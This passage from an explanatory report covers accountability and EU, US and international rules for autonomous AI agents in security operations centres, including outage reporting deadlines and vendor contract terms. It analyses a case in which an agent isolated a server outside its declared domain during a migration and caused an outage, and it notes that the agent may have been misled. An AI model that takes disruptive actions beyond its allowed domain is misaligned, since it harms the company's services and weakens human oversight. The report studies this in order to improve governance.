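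Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the intervention probability is 50%, as in the earlier night-time example. The isolation was outside the domain, and the company failed none of the seven conditions, so the score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

If the company had declared that the agent may act during migrations, the same outage would score only 0.15. The formula therefore rewards a company for declaring a wide domain. The third condition partly offsets this because a wider domain needs more testing, but only if an auditor checks that the tests cover all of it.

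### A named owner without power

The agent's registry entry names an engineer as its owner. One objection to naming an owner is that this person may take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The objection is partly right about the migration case. The analyst on duty had 41 seconds to cancel the isolation at three in the morning, and the owner was probably asleep, so neither can fairly be held responsible for failing to stop it. If an alert about the outage had arrived, the analyst might be responsible for the 35 minutes that passed before anyone noticed the mistake. The owner had much longer to connect the change calendar. But if the owner had asked for access to the calendar and a manager had refused, the manager should be held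 responsible for the gap.

SecODD helps a little, because a low intervention probability raises the organisation's score. But Kang and colleagues put the organisation and the supervisor in one row of their record, so a company could pass its own score on to an employee. A company should record the two separately, write down what each named person can change without approval, and keep the requests managers turned down.

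European law also limits how far a company can delegate responsibility to lower-level staff. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires a company's management body to approve and oversee the company's security measures, and members of that body can be liable for breaches of this duty. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, gives the management body ultimate responsibility for technology risk. A named owner is still useful, because someone has to know the agent well enough to repair it.

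### Binding law and guidance

For a company in the EU, the main documents differ widely in legal force:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Act, duty to support staff's AI literacy | Binding now on companies that provide or use AI systems |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems only |
| European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems | Not binding |
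| NIS2 | Binding through national laws, mostly on medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors |
| DORA | Binding on financial firms since January 2025 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Binding on organisations that handle personal data |
| NIST control overlays | Guidance, with no draft for agents yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
| Five Eyes guidance on agents | Advice |
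| SecODD | Research proposal |

The European Commission's guidelines can still matter in practice. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark. Outside the EU, there may be even less law on the subject. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but according to Kang and colleagues, neither it nor the country's security guidance sets detailed rules for what autonomous AI agents may do in security operations.

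### Whether the AI Act's high-risk duties reach SOC agents

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging and human oversight. Companies that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

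Most SOC agents will probably remain outside the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a water or electricity supply. But recital 55, in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply the same exclusion. Their exempt examples include a decoy system that neutralises threats in real time, so an agent apparently does not lose the exemption by acting on its own. The guidelines also limit the critical infrastructure category to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical.

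The position is less clear for an agent that can isolate computers controlling physical equipment. Under the amended Act, a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers health, safety or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough, whatever the system's stated purpose. A recital helps interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page exempts a cybersecurity monitor for an electricity grid, but that monitor only alerts staff and runs separately from the physical controls. An operator whose agent can cut off a pump controller should get legal advice before relying on the exemption.

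An ordinary company's agent is more likely to become high-risk through its use in employment. Annex III includes AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. The European Commission exempts systems that an employer uses only to protect property and company assets, which should cover an agent that reads login records to find intruders. The agent would lose this exemption if the company also had it score employees as security risks and used the scores in appraisals. Having a manager sign the appraisals would not change this, because the draft also covers decisions in which a person relies significantly on the system's output.

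The length of a suspension matters too. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a tutoring platform whose AI suspends tutors with low ratings for a month and later closes their accounts. The Commission treats this as ending the working relationship. A SOC agent that disables an account for a morning because of a stolen password is a very different case.

AI in regulated products follows a separate test. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the system must be either the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require a third-party assessment. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) notes that the draft guidance lists cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope. The test could apply to an agent built into a medical device, but probably not to one sold as ordinary SOC software.

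Under the European Union's amended rules, a type of high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without new obligations until its design changes significantly. Vendors update agents often, so a company should ask which updates the vendor would consider significant.

### When an agent causes an outage

NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so an outage can qualify even without an attacker. An organisation must report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. DORA replaces these reporting rules for financial firms. The GDPR applies separately if the outage involves personal data.

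| | NIS2 | DORA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A significant incident | A major technology incident | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| First report | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Next report | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of the first report | Further details as they emerge |
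| Final report | Within a month of the second report | Within a month of the second report | No fixed date |

The 70-minute outage in the migration case may be reportable, depending on the kind of company. For cloud providers, the EU's detailed NIS2 rules count a complete service outage of more than 30 minutes as a significant incident. The rules exempt scheduled interruptions, but that exemption would not apply just because the outage happened during a migration, since nobody had scheduled the isolation.

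For a bank, an incident without malicious access is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of several thresholds. A 70-minute outage is below the two-hour threshold for downtime. At the hypothetical cost of €100,000 an hour used earlier, it would cost about €117,000, above the €100,000 threshold for economic loss. If it also affected more than 10% of the clients who use the service, the bank would have to report the outage.

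Under the GDPR, even a temporary loss of access to personal data can be a breach. An online shop that could not open its order history for an hour would probably not have to report it, while a hospital that could not open patient records might. Both would have to document it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

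These deadlines give the SOC a practical reason to keep decision records. A company must state in its NIS2 early warning, due within 24 hours, whether it suspects a malicious act. Without a record, it may not know by then whether an attacker misled the agent.

### When an agent reads staff data or disables an account

The amended AI Act leaves data protection law in force, so the GDPR applies to a SOC agent even if the agent is not high-risk. A company needs a legal basis before the agent reads employees' emails or login histories. Consent is a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. Companies usually rely on their legitimate interest in security, which the GDPR recognises when the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

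Even on that basis, the company has to tell staff about the monitoring, collect only the data needed for the task, and delete it when it is no longer needed. It cannot freely reuse the agent's traces to check whether employees arrive late. If the monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk, as systematic monitoring of employees often is, the company has to assess the monitoring's impact beforehand. National employment law may add further duties, such as consulting a works council.

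Article 22 of the GDPR may apply when an AI agent disables an employee's account. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing email for an hour is probably not such an effect, but a shift worker who cannot clock in and loses a week's pay may have suffered one. Where the GDPR allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

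The decision may still fall under Article 22 even if an analyst formally approves it. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an analyst who approves every request in nine seconds. A simple safeguard is to give locked-out employees a phone number they can call at any hour to reach someone who can check the evidence and restore access.

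### NIST's overlays and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST is also working on security controls for agents, separately from its identity project. US federal agencies have to use its catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of these controls, tailored to a particular use.

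NIST plans one control overlay for single agents and another for several agents that work together. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both as proposed use cases and offers no draft of either. Only the overlay for predictive AI, such as systems that score or classify, has an outline. Until the agent overlays appear, a SOC can apply existing controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, including AC-6 on least privilege and AU-10 on non-repudiation.

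ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, concerns the organisation more than the agent. It requires management to set an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, run internal audits and correct faults. Its controls cover event logs and the division of responsibilities with suppliers. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard. Certification shows that the company has a system for managing AI, but not that its agent checks for migrations before isolating a server.

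### What a contract with a vendor should secure

When a vendor runs the agent, the company sees and controls only what the contract allows. The law may require some of the contract's terms. If the vendor handles personal data for the company, the GDPR requires the contract to make the vendor follow documented instructions, use subcontractors only with permission, help with breaches, allow audits, and return or delete the data when the service ends. DORA requires financial firms to agree terms on service levels, data locations, termination and help during incidents. For critical functions, it also requires inspection rights and an exit plan.

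Neither law mentions traces or model versions, so a SOC has to ask for those itself. The time limits here are suggestions:

| Subject | Term to ask for | Use in the migration case |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Export of traces, working text and decision records within an hour, with 12 months' storage | Shows that the agent never opened the calendar |
| Versions | 30 days' notice of a new model, and the right to test it in shadow mode first | Shows whether an update caused the mistake |
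| Testing | Test reports and a list of known weaknesses | Shows whether the vendor knew that bulk renaming misled the agent |
| Stopping | The company can block the agent without the vendor's help | Lets the analyst act at 03:40 |
| Incidents | Notice within four hours, and a phone number answered at any time | Leaves time to meet the legal deadlines |
| Investigation | The vendor preserves evidence and makes its subcontractors do the same | Keeps the model provider's logs |
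| Data use | No training on the company's logs without permission | Protects staff data and details of the company's defences |
| Exit | Records in a usable format, and proof that the vendor has revoked all access | Keeps the evidence after a change of vendor |

The investigation term matters most for the model provider, because the company usually has no contract with that provider. If the agent vendor has not obtained the provider's logs, it cannot pass them on. Kang and colleagues would also bar vendors of advisory agents from advertising "full autonomy" or "zero false positives". A company can get some of that protection now by having the vendor put its accuracy claims into the contract.

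The contract also determines who pays. If the outage costs 400,000 and the vendor's liability is capped at its annual fee of 60,000, the company bears at least 340,000, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. A higher cap would shift more of the cost to the vendor but would not transfer the company's legal duties. Under DORA, for example, a bank remains fully responsible for its own compliance when another company runs the agent.
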